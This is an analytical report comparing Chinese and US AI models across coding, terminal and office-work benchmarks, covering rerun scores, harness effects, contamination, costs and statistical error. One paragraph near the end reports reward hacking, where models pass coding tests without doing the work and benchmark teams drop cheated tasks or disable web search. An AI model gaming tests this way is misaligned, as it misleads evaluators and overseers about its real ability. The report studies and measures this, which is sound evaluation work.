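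Longer answers reduce such savings. Moonshot AI published average output lengths for seven reasoning tests, and Kimi K2.5 wrote 1.4 to 2 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro. On IMO-AnswerBench, K2.5 used 36,000 tokens per problem and Gemini used 18,000. At $3 and $12 per million output tokens, K2.5's answers cost about 11 cents each and Gemini's about 22. Across the seven tests, K2.5 was two to three times cheaper per answer, though four times cheaper per token. It scored higher than Gemini on only one of the tests, the AIME.

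The cost of agent tasks is harder to work out from what Moonshot disclosed. K2.5's Agent Swarm feature splits a job among many copies of the model that work in parallel. This raised its score on WideSearch, a test of collecting large amounts of information from the web, from 72.7 to 79.0 percent and moved it from behind Opus 4.5 to ahead. Moonshot reported how much time the copies saved but not how much extra computation they used, as *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* pointed out.

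## Standard coding tests rerun by outsiders

Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance all published SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched their models. The SWE-bench team and a testing company have each run most of these models on the benchmark, using the same harness for every model. The Chinese models scored four to seven points lower than their developers had reported. The US models also scored lower than reported, by about as much in the SWE-bench team's run but by less in the company's.

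### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each task starts from a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with a real software project. The tester loads the project's code, as it was before programmers dealt with the issue, into an isolated container. The model reads the issue, looks through the code and edits it. It can run the program and write its own tests, but it can't see the tests that decide its score. After the model submits its work, the tester runs those hidden tests on the changed code. The model gets no credit for a partial fix, because the code must pass every required test.

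The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. According to SWE-bench, human reviewers then chose 500 with clear descriptions, correct tests and enough information for a solution, in a collaboration with OpenAI. Of the 500, 231 come from Django, a framework for building websites, 75 from the algebra program SymPy, and only one from the web framework Flask. The *SWE-bench Verified* results page from the testing company Vals AI lists 455 of the tasks as taking less than an hour and only three as taking more than four hours. A high score therefore shows skill at small, well-described repairs in famous Python projects. The issues and their solutions have been public for years, so models may also have been trained on them.

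### Two reruns in the same harness

In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran the current models through the test using mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that gives every model the same instructions and only one tool, the bash command line. Willison (2026) listed the ten best results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* and welcomed them because the labs had not reported the scores themselves. Vals AI also used mini-SWE-agent, so the two sets of results should be similar. The table compares both with the developers' scores, in percent.

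| Model | Developer's score | Benchmark authors | Drop | Vals AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 4.1 | 76.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 7.2 | 75.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | – | – | 76.4 | gain of 0.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 4.4 | 74.2 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 5.0 | 71.4 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 5.4 | 70.0 | 6.8 |

Kimi K2.5's rerun score is slightly uncertain. Willison's description of the chart gives 71.4 percent, but the description lists eleven values for ten models, so some of the lower values may be off by one place. In that case, Kimi K2.5's score would be 70.8 percent, a drop of 6.0 points.

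In the benchmark authors' run, the Chinese models' scores did not drop more than the American models' scores, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. In Vals AI's run, the Chinese models lost about two points more than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did, while Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. The two runs differ mostly on GPT-5.2, which scored three points higher in Vals AI's run. The average drop over the two runs is 4.3 points for Opus 4.5, 5.2 for M2.5, 5.7 for both GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, and 6.1 for Kimi K2.5.

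MiniMax's claim to be level with the US models on this test holds up fairly well. M2.5 was one point behind Opus 4.5 in the authors' run and 2.2 behind in Vals AI's, and it beat GPT-5.2 in one run and lost to it in the other. GLM-5 was four to five points behind Opus 4.5, compared with three in Zhipu's table. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro changed most. Zhipu and Moonshot had both reported small leads over Gemini, but in Vals AI's run it beat GLM-5 by 5.0 points and Kimi K2.5 by 6.4.

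Vals AI also tested Alibaba's hosted model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which scored 71.2 percent, about the same as GLM-5. Neither Willison's list nor Vals AI's table includes Seed2.0 Pro, so this section has no outside result to compare with ByteDance's figure of 76.5 percent.

The US companies had newer models by the time of the authors' run. Opus 4.6 scored 75.6 percent, slightly below both Opus 4.5 and M2.5. Vals AI instead scored Opus 4.6 at 78.2 percent, GPT-5.3-Codex at 78.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.8, all at least 3.8 points above the best Chinese model.

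The models differ mostly on the longer tasks. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.5 resolved 88 percent of the tasks that take less than 15 minutes, and the four Chinese models resolved between 84 and 87 percent. On tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, Opus 4.5 resolved 75 percent, M2.5 71, GLM-5 69, Qwen3.5-Plus 68 and Kimi K2.5 66. Only 45 tasks take longer than an hour, too few to distinguish models with such similar scores.

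### Reasoning effort, missing tasks and chance

Reasoning settings, as well as the harness, differed between the developers' runs and the rerun in Willison's list, where nearly all the models are labeled "high reasoning". For GPT-5.2, this is one step below xhigh, the setting under which Zhipu's table lists the 80.0 percent published in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. Lower effort may therefore explain part of its drop. Kimi K2.5 was also rerun with high reasoning, although Moonshot got its best results with thinking switched off. Vals AI used the providers' default settings, except that it raised the limit on output length to the maximum.

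Developers have also skipped tasks that would not run on their machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI tested on 477 of the 500 tasks. If OpenAI also skipped 23 tasks for GPT-5.2, the model's score of 80.0 percent would drop to 76.3 percent on the full set in the worst case, where it failed all 23. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs and expects the effect to be negligible.

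Scores also vary by chance when a model attempts the same tasks again. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), an academic study from August, M2.5 resolved an average of 75.7 percent of tasks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 to 3.5 for the other models. A single rerun can easily be two points too high or too low, and the differences between the average drops are no larger than that. The two reruns are therefore weak evidence that the Chinese developers inflated their scores more than OpenAI and Anthropic did, though Vals AI's results leave room for a small difference.

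### Terminal-Bench 2.0

The Chinese models did worse on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task contains written instructions, a container to work in, a set of tests and a sample solution that shows the task can be done. One task is to train a Yelp review classifier that is smaller than 150 megabytes and reaches an accuracy of at least 0.62 on unseen reviews. As on SWE-bench, a model must pass all of a task's tests to get credit for it.

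The scores below are from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, last updated in June 2026. Vals AI ran every model once per task in Terminus 2.

| Model | Tasks solved | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 52 | 58.4 | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49 | 55.1 | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 48 | 53.9 | $1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 51.7 | $0.47 |
| GLM-5 | 44 | 49.4 | $0.25 |
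| MiniMax M2.5 | 37 | 41.6 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 37 | 41.6 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36 | 40.4 | $0.14 |

GLM-5 scored 6.8 points below the 56.2 percent that Zhipu reported, and Kimi K2.5 scored about ten points below Moonshot's 50.8 percent. Opus 4.5 with thinking off and Gemini 3 Pro scored within two points of the figures Zhipu listed for them, and GPT-5.2 scored 2.3 points below its listed figure. The Chinese scores therefore shrank more on this test. GLM-5 still solved only two fewer tasks than GPT-5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three Chinese models solved nine or ten fewer tasks than GPT-5.2 and 15 or 16 fewer than Opus 4.5 at its best, and the larger of those gaps is unlikely to be due to chance.

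GLM-5 may have lost points in Vals AI's test because it had less time. Zhipu allowed two hours per task with Terminus-2 and set no time limit in Claude Code, and *GLM-5* reports a score of 56.2 percent in both. Vals AI used the benchmark's standard configuration, which has a time limit, and GLM-5 was slower there than the US models, taking nearly 15 minutes per task against 10 to 12 for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. MiniMax also gave its model two hours in its own tests, and reran any task on which the final response was empty.

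Moonshot turned off Kimi K2.5's thinking mode for this test because the mode did not work properly with the way Terminus-2 stores a conversation. Vals AI does not list which mode it used. If it left thinking on, Kimi's score may reflect that incompatibility more than the model's ability.

The test itself also had faults, and in May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 with corrections to 28 of the 89 tasks. Most of the retested models improved, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 percent. That is more than the gap between GLM-5 and any of the three US models in Vals AI's table, so the version 2.0 rankings warrant some caution.

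### The same model in different harnesses

The clearest evidence on harnesses comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, a competitor of both Moonshot and Anthropic. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares the team's own small coding model with several rival models, which the team ran in a range of harnesses. Kimi K2.5 is the only one of the six Chinese flagships included. The rows marked "launch" show the scores from Moonshot's table.

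| Test and harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, launch | 80.9 | 76.8 | 4.1 |
| – SWE-agent | 78.2 | 73.2 | 5.0 |
| – mini-SWE-agent | 77.8 | 70.8 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, launch | 77.5 | 73.0 | 4.5 |
| – SWE-agent | 71.7 | 63.7 | 8.0 |
| – mini-SWE-agent | 71.8 | 62.3 | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, launch | 55.4 | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| – SWE-agent | 51.6 | 47.3 | 4.3 |
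| – mini-SWE-agent | 50.2 | 42.8 | 7.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, launch | 59.3 | 50.8 | 8.5 |
| – Terminus 2, JSON format | 57.3 | 49.4 | 7.9 |
| – Terminus 2, XML format | 58.4 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| – Claude Code | 53.9 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| – Qwen Code | 51.7 | 27.5 | 24.2 |

Kimi K2.5 trailed Opus 4.5 in every harness, by four to 45 points. Moonshot's Terminal-Bench score looks sound under the conditions Moonshot chose, because the Qwen team came within 1.4 points of it using the same JSON format for the commands a model sends to the harness. Changing only that format, from JSON to XML, lowered Kimi K2.5's score by more than ten points and raised Opus 4.5's by one. Moonshot's launch figures held up worst on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Kimi K2.5 lost at least nine points and Opus 4.5 about six, so the gap roughly doubled.

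Moonshot seems to have been generous to its rival on SWE-bench Pro. It measured Opus 4.5 at 55.4 percent, while Anthropic had reported 51.6 percent, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS got 51.4 percent for Opus 4.5 when it ran the test's 731 public tasks in Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent in the same run.

A score as low as 9 percent probably means that the model often wrote commands in the wrong format. Each harness requires its own format, and even a correct solution fails if the harness can't read the commands. The Qwen team separately tested how well ten models followed formats from five programming tools. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 followed one format 100 percent of the time and another 0 percent. US models have the same problem. GPT-5.2 ranged from 14 to 84 percent and had the lowest average of the ten, which might also help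 explain why its SWE-bench results vary so much.

Training is one source of these differences. When the Qwen team trained models on records of work done in one harness, the models improved in that harness, but little of the gain carried over to others. A developer that trains and tests in the same harness will thus report a score that many users cannot reproduce. MiniMax got its 80.2 percent in Claude Code, after replacing the standard instructions with its own. It also reported that M2.5 scored 79.7 percent in Droid and 76.1 in OpenCode, both with default instructions. The OpenCode score is almost the same as the benchmark team's 75.8, so most of M2.5's drop was already visible in MiniMax's launch post. Opus 4.6 scored 78.9 in Droid and 75.9 in OpenCode, so the two models remained nearly tied in both.

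A common harness makes a comparison fair in that no model gets better tools or instructions refined for it. But its scores don't show what a model can do with tools it was trained to use, and some models do much better with them. CAIS found that OpenAI's models always did better on SWE-bench Pro in Codex, the company's own programming tool, than in Terminus 2. GPT-5.4 rose from 50.5 to 54.7 percent, its smallest version from 37.4 to 52.1, and the older GPT-5 by about 25 points. A company's own tool is not always better, though. Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists Gemini 3 Pro at 74.4 percent in Terminus 2 and 66.3 in Google's Gemini CLI.

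Which score is more useful depends on how someone will use the model. A subscriber to Codex or Claude Code gets the model and the harness together, so the developer's score may be close to the performance they will get. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 has to choose a harness, and that choice could affect performance more than the difference between Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

### Cost per task

In Vals AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, a task cost $0.17 with Kimi K2.5, $0.45 with GLM-5 and $0.46 with M2.5, compared with $0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro, $1.05 for Opus 4.5 and $1.45 for GPT-5.2. MiniMax had put M2.5's cost per task on this test at a tenth of Opus 4.6's, but Vals AI found it was more than a third ($0.46 against $1.22). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, M2.5 did cost less than a tenth as much as Opus 4.6.

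Qwen3.5-Plus cost $0.96 per task on SWE-bench Verified, nearly as much as Opus 4.5, although its price per token is about a tenth of Anthropic's. It used twice as many tokens as Opus 4.5, but that explains only part of the difference. Agents resend much of the same text at every step, so differences in how much each provider discounts repeated text may explain the rest.

### Later and harder versions

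SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0 percent in Vals AI's run, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 had scored 95.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 93.4, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. Models with similar scores on this test can differ much more on others. GLM 5.2 scored 82.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, Terminal-Bench reports 5.1 percent for GLM 5.2 and 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, with both models run in Claude Code.

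## Coding tests built from new problems

SWE-bench's tasks and their solutions have been public since late 2023, so its scores may suffer from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A test can largely avoid this by using problems that programmers solved only after the models' training ended. SWE-rebench, run by a research team at the cloud company Nebius, collects such problems every month. GLM-5 was almost ten points behind the best model in the January 2026 round and 2.5 points behind in the February round. The team changed its rules between the two rounds, and each had at most 57 problems.

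### How SWE-rebench works

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds the problems automatically. It searches GitHub for issues that programmers resolved with an accepted pull request (a proposed code change) that includes tests. The program runs those tests on the old code, where at least one must fail, then adds the fix and checks that all the failed tests now pass. Of about 450,000 candidates in the first collection, 21,336 passed the filters and checks.

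The benchmark itself uses a narrower selection. In the 2025 version, all problems were in Python, each original fix changed at most three files, and a language model rated each problem as low to moderate in difficulty. So SWE-rebench, like SWE-bench Verified, mostly measures small repairs, but in a much wider range of projects. The 57 problems for February 2026 come from 46 projects.

Because SWE-rebench adds new problems every month, nobody checks each one by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a problem's tests were fair, but it agreed with human reviewers only 67 percent of the time. Some problems may therefore be impossible to solve from their descriptions, and SWE-rebench warns that this may make scores lower than on SWE-bench Verified.

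Every model works in the same simple agent, with the same instructions and a 128,000-token context window. The team runs each model five times on every problem and reports the average resolved rate, pass@5, token use and cost.

SWE-rebench also marks a score as potentially contaminated if any problem in the set is older than the model's release. This applies to the scores of GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the January problems, since all three models came out in February. The risk of contamination is probably small, because developers finish collecting most of their training data well before a release.

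### The January and February results

The January scores below come from *GLM-5* and the news site AI-RADAR, and the February scores from SWE-rebench (2026). All are percentages.

| Model | January, resolved (48 problems) | February, resolved (57 problems) | Gain | February, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 | 13.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 51.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 51.0 | 64.4 | 13.4 | 73.7 |
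| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.7 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.8 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 | 20.7 | 70.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6 | 54.6 | 15.0 | 63.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 58.5 | 20.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | – | 59.9 | – | 71.9 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | – | 59.6 | – | 71.9 |

Zhipu's report lists Opus 4.6 at 52.9 percent for January, but this seems to be a labelling error. AI-RADAR attributes that score to Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and gives 51.7 percent for Opus 4.6 in the common agent. SWE-rebench's January notes support AI-RADAR's version. They rank Claude Code first on pass@5, and the highest pass@5 in Zhipu's table is in the row labelled Opus 4.6.

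Only the January round includes all three US models that the Chinese developers compared their own with. GLM-5 was 1.7 points behind Opus 4.5, 4.6 behind Gemini 3 Pro and 9.6 behind GPT-5.2 at xhigh reasoning effort. MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 trailed all three by larger margins. M2.5 nearly tied Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but was 4.2 points behind it on SWE-rebench. ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro is in neither round, so SWE-rebench gives no evidence about its coding.

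On the new problems in the January results, GLM-5 scored 30 points lower than in outside reruns of SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.5 33 and MiniMax M2.5 35. Among the US models, Gemini 3 Pro fell by 30 points and Opus 4.5 by 33, while GPT-5.2 fell by only about 23. The results give little sign that the Chinese models owed more of their SWE-bench Verified scores to memorised answers than the US models did, which should have made them lose more on new problems. All the models may have benefited from contamination to some degree, since part of each drop could come from memorised answers and part from harder or faulty problems.

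### Changes to the rules in February

For the February round, the team removed a worked demonstration from the instructions, dropped a limit of 80 steps per problem, and began supplying the names of functions that the tests call. Any of these changes could have helped some models more than others.

In the demonstration, an agent repairs a short program that should print the first ten prime numbers but includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The agent runs the program, sees the wrong output, corrects the end of a loop, reruns the program and submits. SWE-rebench decided that modern models could plan their work and follow the command format without such an example. An example in an unfamiliar style might have distracted some of them. This may have happened to Kimi K2.5, because its Terminal-Bench score had dropped by more than ten points when the Qwen team changed only its command format.

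The old 80-step limit hurt models that work in many small steps. In February, DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 84 turns per problem on average and Step 3.5 Flash about 98, so the limit would have cut off many of their attempts. GLM-5 used 2.2 million tokens per problem, compared with 1.3 million for Opus 4.6 and 1.0 million for GPT-5.2, so it may have needed more than 80 steps on its longer attempts. An earlier Zhipu model, GLM-4.6, had reached the limit about twice as often as its predecessor.

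However, the limit cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Kimi K2.5 gained as much as GLM-5 but used only 1.5 million tokens per problem, not much more than Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 used 2.3 million and gained much less. When the team doubled the limit for GPT-5 in September 2025, the model's resolved rate rose only from 36.3 to 38.3 percent.

When an issue asks for a new feature, the hidden tests may call it through a function named in the original fix. A model that writes a working function under a different name then fails unfairly. Badertdinov and colleagues had excluded problems whose tests produced this error. In February, the team gave models the name, inputs and purpose of each such function for some problems, which also let it test larger tasks fairly. This should help every model, especially those that guess names badly.

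Changes to the common agent may account for roughly eight points of Opus 4.6's gain between the rounds. Opus 4.6 gained 13.6 points in that agent, while Claude Code, a separate harness that never had the demonstration or the step limit, gained only 5.5, rising from 52.9 to 58.4 percent. The estimate is rough because Claude Code sometimes asks the user a question and waits, which can end an automated run without a fix, and this may have happened more often in one round than in the other.

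SWE-rebench changed its problems and its rules at the same time, so the published scores don't show how much each change affected the results. The new rules probably raised every model's score, but it is less clear that they favoured GLM-5.

### How much could be chance

The errors that SWE-rebench publishes look reassuringly small: 0.66 points for Opus 4.6 in February and 0.86 for GLM-5. But they cover only repeated runs on the same problems, not the luck of which problems programmers happened to solve on GitHub that month. For GLM-5, the standard error from the choice of problems is about

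January: √(0.421 × 0.579 / 48) ≈ 7.1 points

February: √(0.628 × 0.372 / 57) ≈ 6.4 points.

The figures for Opus 4.6 are almost the same, 7.2 and 6.3 points. They slightly overstate the error because averaging five runs removes some of the noise, but most of the error would remain even with unlimited runs. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 problems in all five runs and 17 in none, so more runs could have changed its result on only a few problems. Using another month's problems could have made a large difference to its score.

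If GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 had attempted different problems in January, the difference between their scores would have had a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the gap itself. They attempted the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. A problem that both models solve, or both fail, adds nothing to the gap, so an unusually easy or hard set of problems largely cancels out. Only the problems on which the models disagree matter. If one model alone solves b problems and the other alone solves c, the standard error of the difference is about

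√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In January, Opus 4.6 solved an average of 4.6 more problems per run than GLM-5. The leaderboard's summary does not show on how many problems their results differed, but 10 is a reasonable guess. The standard error would then be √(10 − 4.6²/48)/48, or 6.4 points. If their results differed on 15 problems, it would be about 8 points. The January gap of 9.6 points is therefore 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors, which suggests that Opus 4.6 is better at this kind of work but does not establish it. In February, the gap was 1.4 problems per run, which is far too small to show a difference on its own.

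The gap shrank by 7 points between the two rounds, but chance in the choice of problems could easily have produced that change even if the new rules had no effect. The rounds used different problems, so their errors are independent, and with 10 disagreements in each round, the standard error of the change is about 8 points.

A similar shift had happened before under fixed rules. Badertdinov and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the December 2024 version of DeepSeek's V3 on problems from January 2025 and on problems from March and April. GPT-4.1's lead fell from 12.0 points to 4.8, even though both problem sets were apparently about twice as large as those of early 2026.

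Both models in a comparison follow the same rules within a round, so it is reasonable to average the gaps from the two rounds. Weighted by the number of problems, GLM-5 was 5.7 points behind Opus 4.6 over the 105 problems, with a standard error of about 4. Kimi K2.5 was 10.0 points behind and MiniMax M2.5 was 11.3 behind, both gaps of roughly two standard errors or more. GPT-5.2 at medium effort was less than a point behind Opus 4.6 in both rounds, so the Chinese models' gaps to GPT-5.2 are nearly as large. On this evidence, GLM-5 was probably somewhat weaker than the best US models, and Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were more clearly weaker.

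The February set also seems to separate strong models poorly. GPT-5.4 scored 62.8 percent, below the older GPT-5.2. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 0.1 points less than GLM-5, and MiniMax M2.7 scored 2.7 points less than M2.5. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which is small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer, scored 58.9 percent, slightly ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex at 58.2.

The gap between strong models in February was small partly because few problems were in the range where such models differ. Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each solved 40 of the 57 problems at least once. Opus 4.6 led GLM-5 because it was more consistent, solving 34 problems in every run against GLM-5's 30. No model solved more than 43 even with five attempts, and some of the remaining problems may have been unsolvable from their descriptions. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that two models would perform equally well on harder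 work.

### Cost per problem

The costs come from the February round. The last column shows the average cost per successful repair, which is the cost per problem divided by the resolved rate.

| Model | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem (millions) | Cost per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.13 | 2.3 | $0.24 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | $0.14 | 3.7 | $0.23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.21 | 1.5 | $0.36 |
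| GPT-5.2, medium | $0.62 | 1.0 | $0.96 |
| GLM-5 | $0.76 | 2.2 | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.12 | 1.3 | $1.72 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $1.18 | 3.0 | $1.97 |

Moonshot had promised strong performance "at a fraction of the cost", and others made the same claim for the February models. Kilo's *MiniMax 2.5 vs. GLM-5 across 3 Coding Tasks [Benchmark & Results]*, a blog post from a company that offers both models in its programming tool, described MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 as nearly level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but much cheaper. The claim is right for MiniMax M2.5, which cost 12 percent of what Opus 4.6 did per problem and 21 percent of what GPT-5.2 did. The Opus figure is close to the tenth that MiniMax had advertised, though Vals AI had measured more than a third on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K2.5 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.6 and a third as much as GPT-5.2.

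The claim mostly fails for GLM-5. It was about a third cheaper than Opus 4.6 but 23 percent more expensive than GPT-5.2, which also scored slightly higher. Zhipu charges less than a quarter of OpenAI's price for output, but most of a coding agent's tokens are input, because it resends earlier text at every step. Zhipu's price for fresh input is a little over half of OpenAI's, and GLM-5 used more than twice as many tokens, which outweighed the lower price.

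GPT-5.2 ran at medium effort, and a higher setting would probably have cost more. Medium is still a fair choice for the comparison because it scored only 0.7 points below xhigh in January.

Qwen3.5 was the most expensive model in the table, even though Alibaba's list prices are among the lowest. Its cost works out at about 40 cents per million tokens, which is OpenRouter's price for fresh input to Qwen3.5-Plus, although 91 percent of the tokens were repeated text. This suggests the team paid, or assumed, the full price for repeated text. It had done so in January for another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, because many hosting companies gave no discount. A customer whose host does give one could pay far less, so the $1.18 partly reflects a particular way of running the model.

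### Later rounds and other new tests

SWE-rebench later moved to larger problem sets. AI-RADAR's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a round with 110 Python problems from March, April and part of May 2026, enough to lower the standard error of a single score to a little under 5 points. By then newer models had replaced most of the February ones. The round included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, and the team still planned to add Qwen3.5.

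*swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) allows much larger samples, with 860 of the benchmark's problems published in monthly sets. A score of 60 percent on all 860 would have a standard error of only 1.7 points. But most of those problems are older than the models of 2026, so using them all brings back the risk of contamination. Private tests such as PortBench, used by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, avoid this risk by keeping their problems unpublished.

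Kilo compared GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 on code it wrote itself, so neither model could have seen the problems before. It created three TypeScript projects, one of them a working application with eight bugs to find and fix. GLM-5 scored 90.5 out of 100 in 44 minutes, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 88.5 in 21 minutes. The test had only three tasks and included no US model, so it cannot show whether either model matched GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6. The result is consistent with SWE-rebench's finding that GLM-5 was the stronger of the two.

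Models can also pass tests built from new problems without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Snorkel AI (2026) found this in a coding benchmark of 100 tasks. To compare models fairly, it ranks them only on tasks that none of the top models managed to cheat on, which removed 12 tasks from one version of its leaderboard. SWE-rebench's team took a similar precaution in February by turning off web search in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because the fix for a real GitHub issue is usually online by the time a model attempts it.

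## Tests of agents at office work, business and web search

Agent tests outside coding are scored by a judge's preferences, the bank balance of a simulated business or the share of questions answered correctly. On the three main tests, GLM-5 was close to Claude Opus 4.5 or ahead of it, while Kimi K2.5 kept up with Opus 4.5 only at web search. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 at office work and at running a simulated business.

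### GDPval-AA: office documents judged in pairs

OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 work assignments from 44 occupations, written with professionals who had an average of 14 years of experience. OpenAI has published 220 of the assignments. In one, a department supervisor at an electronics shop needs a daily task list that employees can initial and a manager can sign. Others call for slides, diagrams or spreadsheets.

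Artificial Analysis runs the 220 public tasks under the name GDPval-AA. Each model works in Stirrup, the company's own harness, where it can run commands and browse the web. In early 2026 it had up to 100 turns per task. A judge then compared two models' files for the same task, without knowing which model had made which, and chose a winner or declared a tie. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the judge was a single model, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis turned the results into Elo scores, with GPT-5.1 without reasoning fixed at 1,000.

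The February scores below come from Zhipu's *GLM-5*, and the later ones from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. If a model has a reasoning mode, its scores are for that mode.

| Model | 15 February | 6 March | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1,606 | 1,619 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 1,462 | 1,462 | 1,467 |
| GLM-5 | 1,409 | 1,413 | 1,395 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,452 |
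| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 1,311 | 1,314 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,288 | 1,289 | 1,285 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | 1,212 | 1,176 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | – | 1,212 | 1,190 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,201 | 1,201 | 1,184 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | – | 1,085 | 1,054 |

GLM-5 had 1,412 points on launch day, and Artificial Analysis' article *GLM-5* placed the model below only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Zhipu called it second only to GPT-5.2, which is true in Zhipu's table because that table omits Opus 4.6.

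The Elo formula turns these gaps into expected win rates. GPT-5.2's 53-point lead over GLM-5 in February means the judge would prefer GPT-5.2's work about 58 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. GLM-5 would win 51 percent of comparisons with Opus 4.5, 67 percent with Kimi K2.5 and 77 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. It would win 25 percent against Opus 4.6, based on the March scores.

In March, each score had a margin of error of about ±30 points, and the difference between two scores had a margin of about ±45. GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 were therefore tied, and GPT-5.2's 49-point lead over GLM-5 was barely outside the margin. Opus 4.6's lead was more than four times the margin.

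By June the tie had turned into a 57-point lead for Opus 4.5. GLM-5 had lost 18 points, while Opus 4.5 had gained 52 in its reasoning mode but only 3 with reasoning off (from 1,416 to 1,419). Comparisons with newer models would probably have shifted both modes' scores, so Artificial Analysis may have rerun one of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes a later version of the test, lists only one attempt per task. If the same was true in early 2026, the published margins of error may leave out much of the variation between a model's attempts at the same task. The safest conclusion is that GLM-5 was close to Opus 4.5, which was perhaps slightly better.

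Gemini 3 Pro does not seem to have favoured its own work when judging, since it gave that work one of the lowest ratings in the table. *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of an interview with the company's founders, reports that they tested the model extensively for this role. Layout or length may still have affected its ratings in ways that helped some models more than others. People also disagree about such work. The benchmark guide labindex puts agreement between graders of GDPval at only 66 to 71 percent.

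The harness affects scores here as much as in coding. Artificial Analysis also tested some of the US companies' consumer chatbots. Opus 4.5 scored 1,319 in the Claude app, 81 points less than in Stirrup, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 972 in Google's app, 229 less than in Stirrup. Someone who used Opus 4.5 through the app in early 2026 might therefore have got worse documents than a programmer who ran GLM-5 in Stirrup.

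Some articles report GDPval-AA results as percentages, which are easy to mistake for the share of tasks completed. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives GLM-5 45 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40 percent. These figures match a formula that Artificial Analysis uses to put Elo scores from a newer office-work test into its composite index:

(1,409 − 500) / 2,000 ≈ 0.45.

Two models released in April overtook GLM-5, previously the best Chinese model. On Artificial Analysis's June leaderboard, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 1,535 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at high effort, scored 1,558. Both were above GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 but below Opus 4.6. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1,890.

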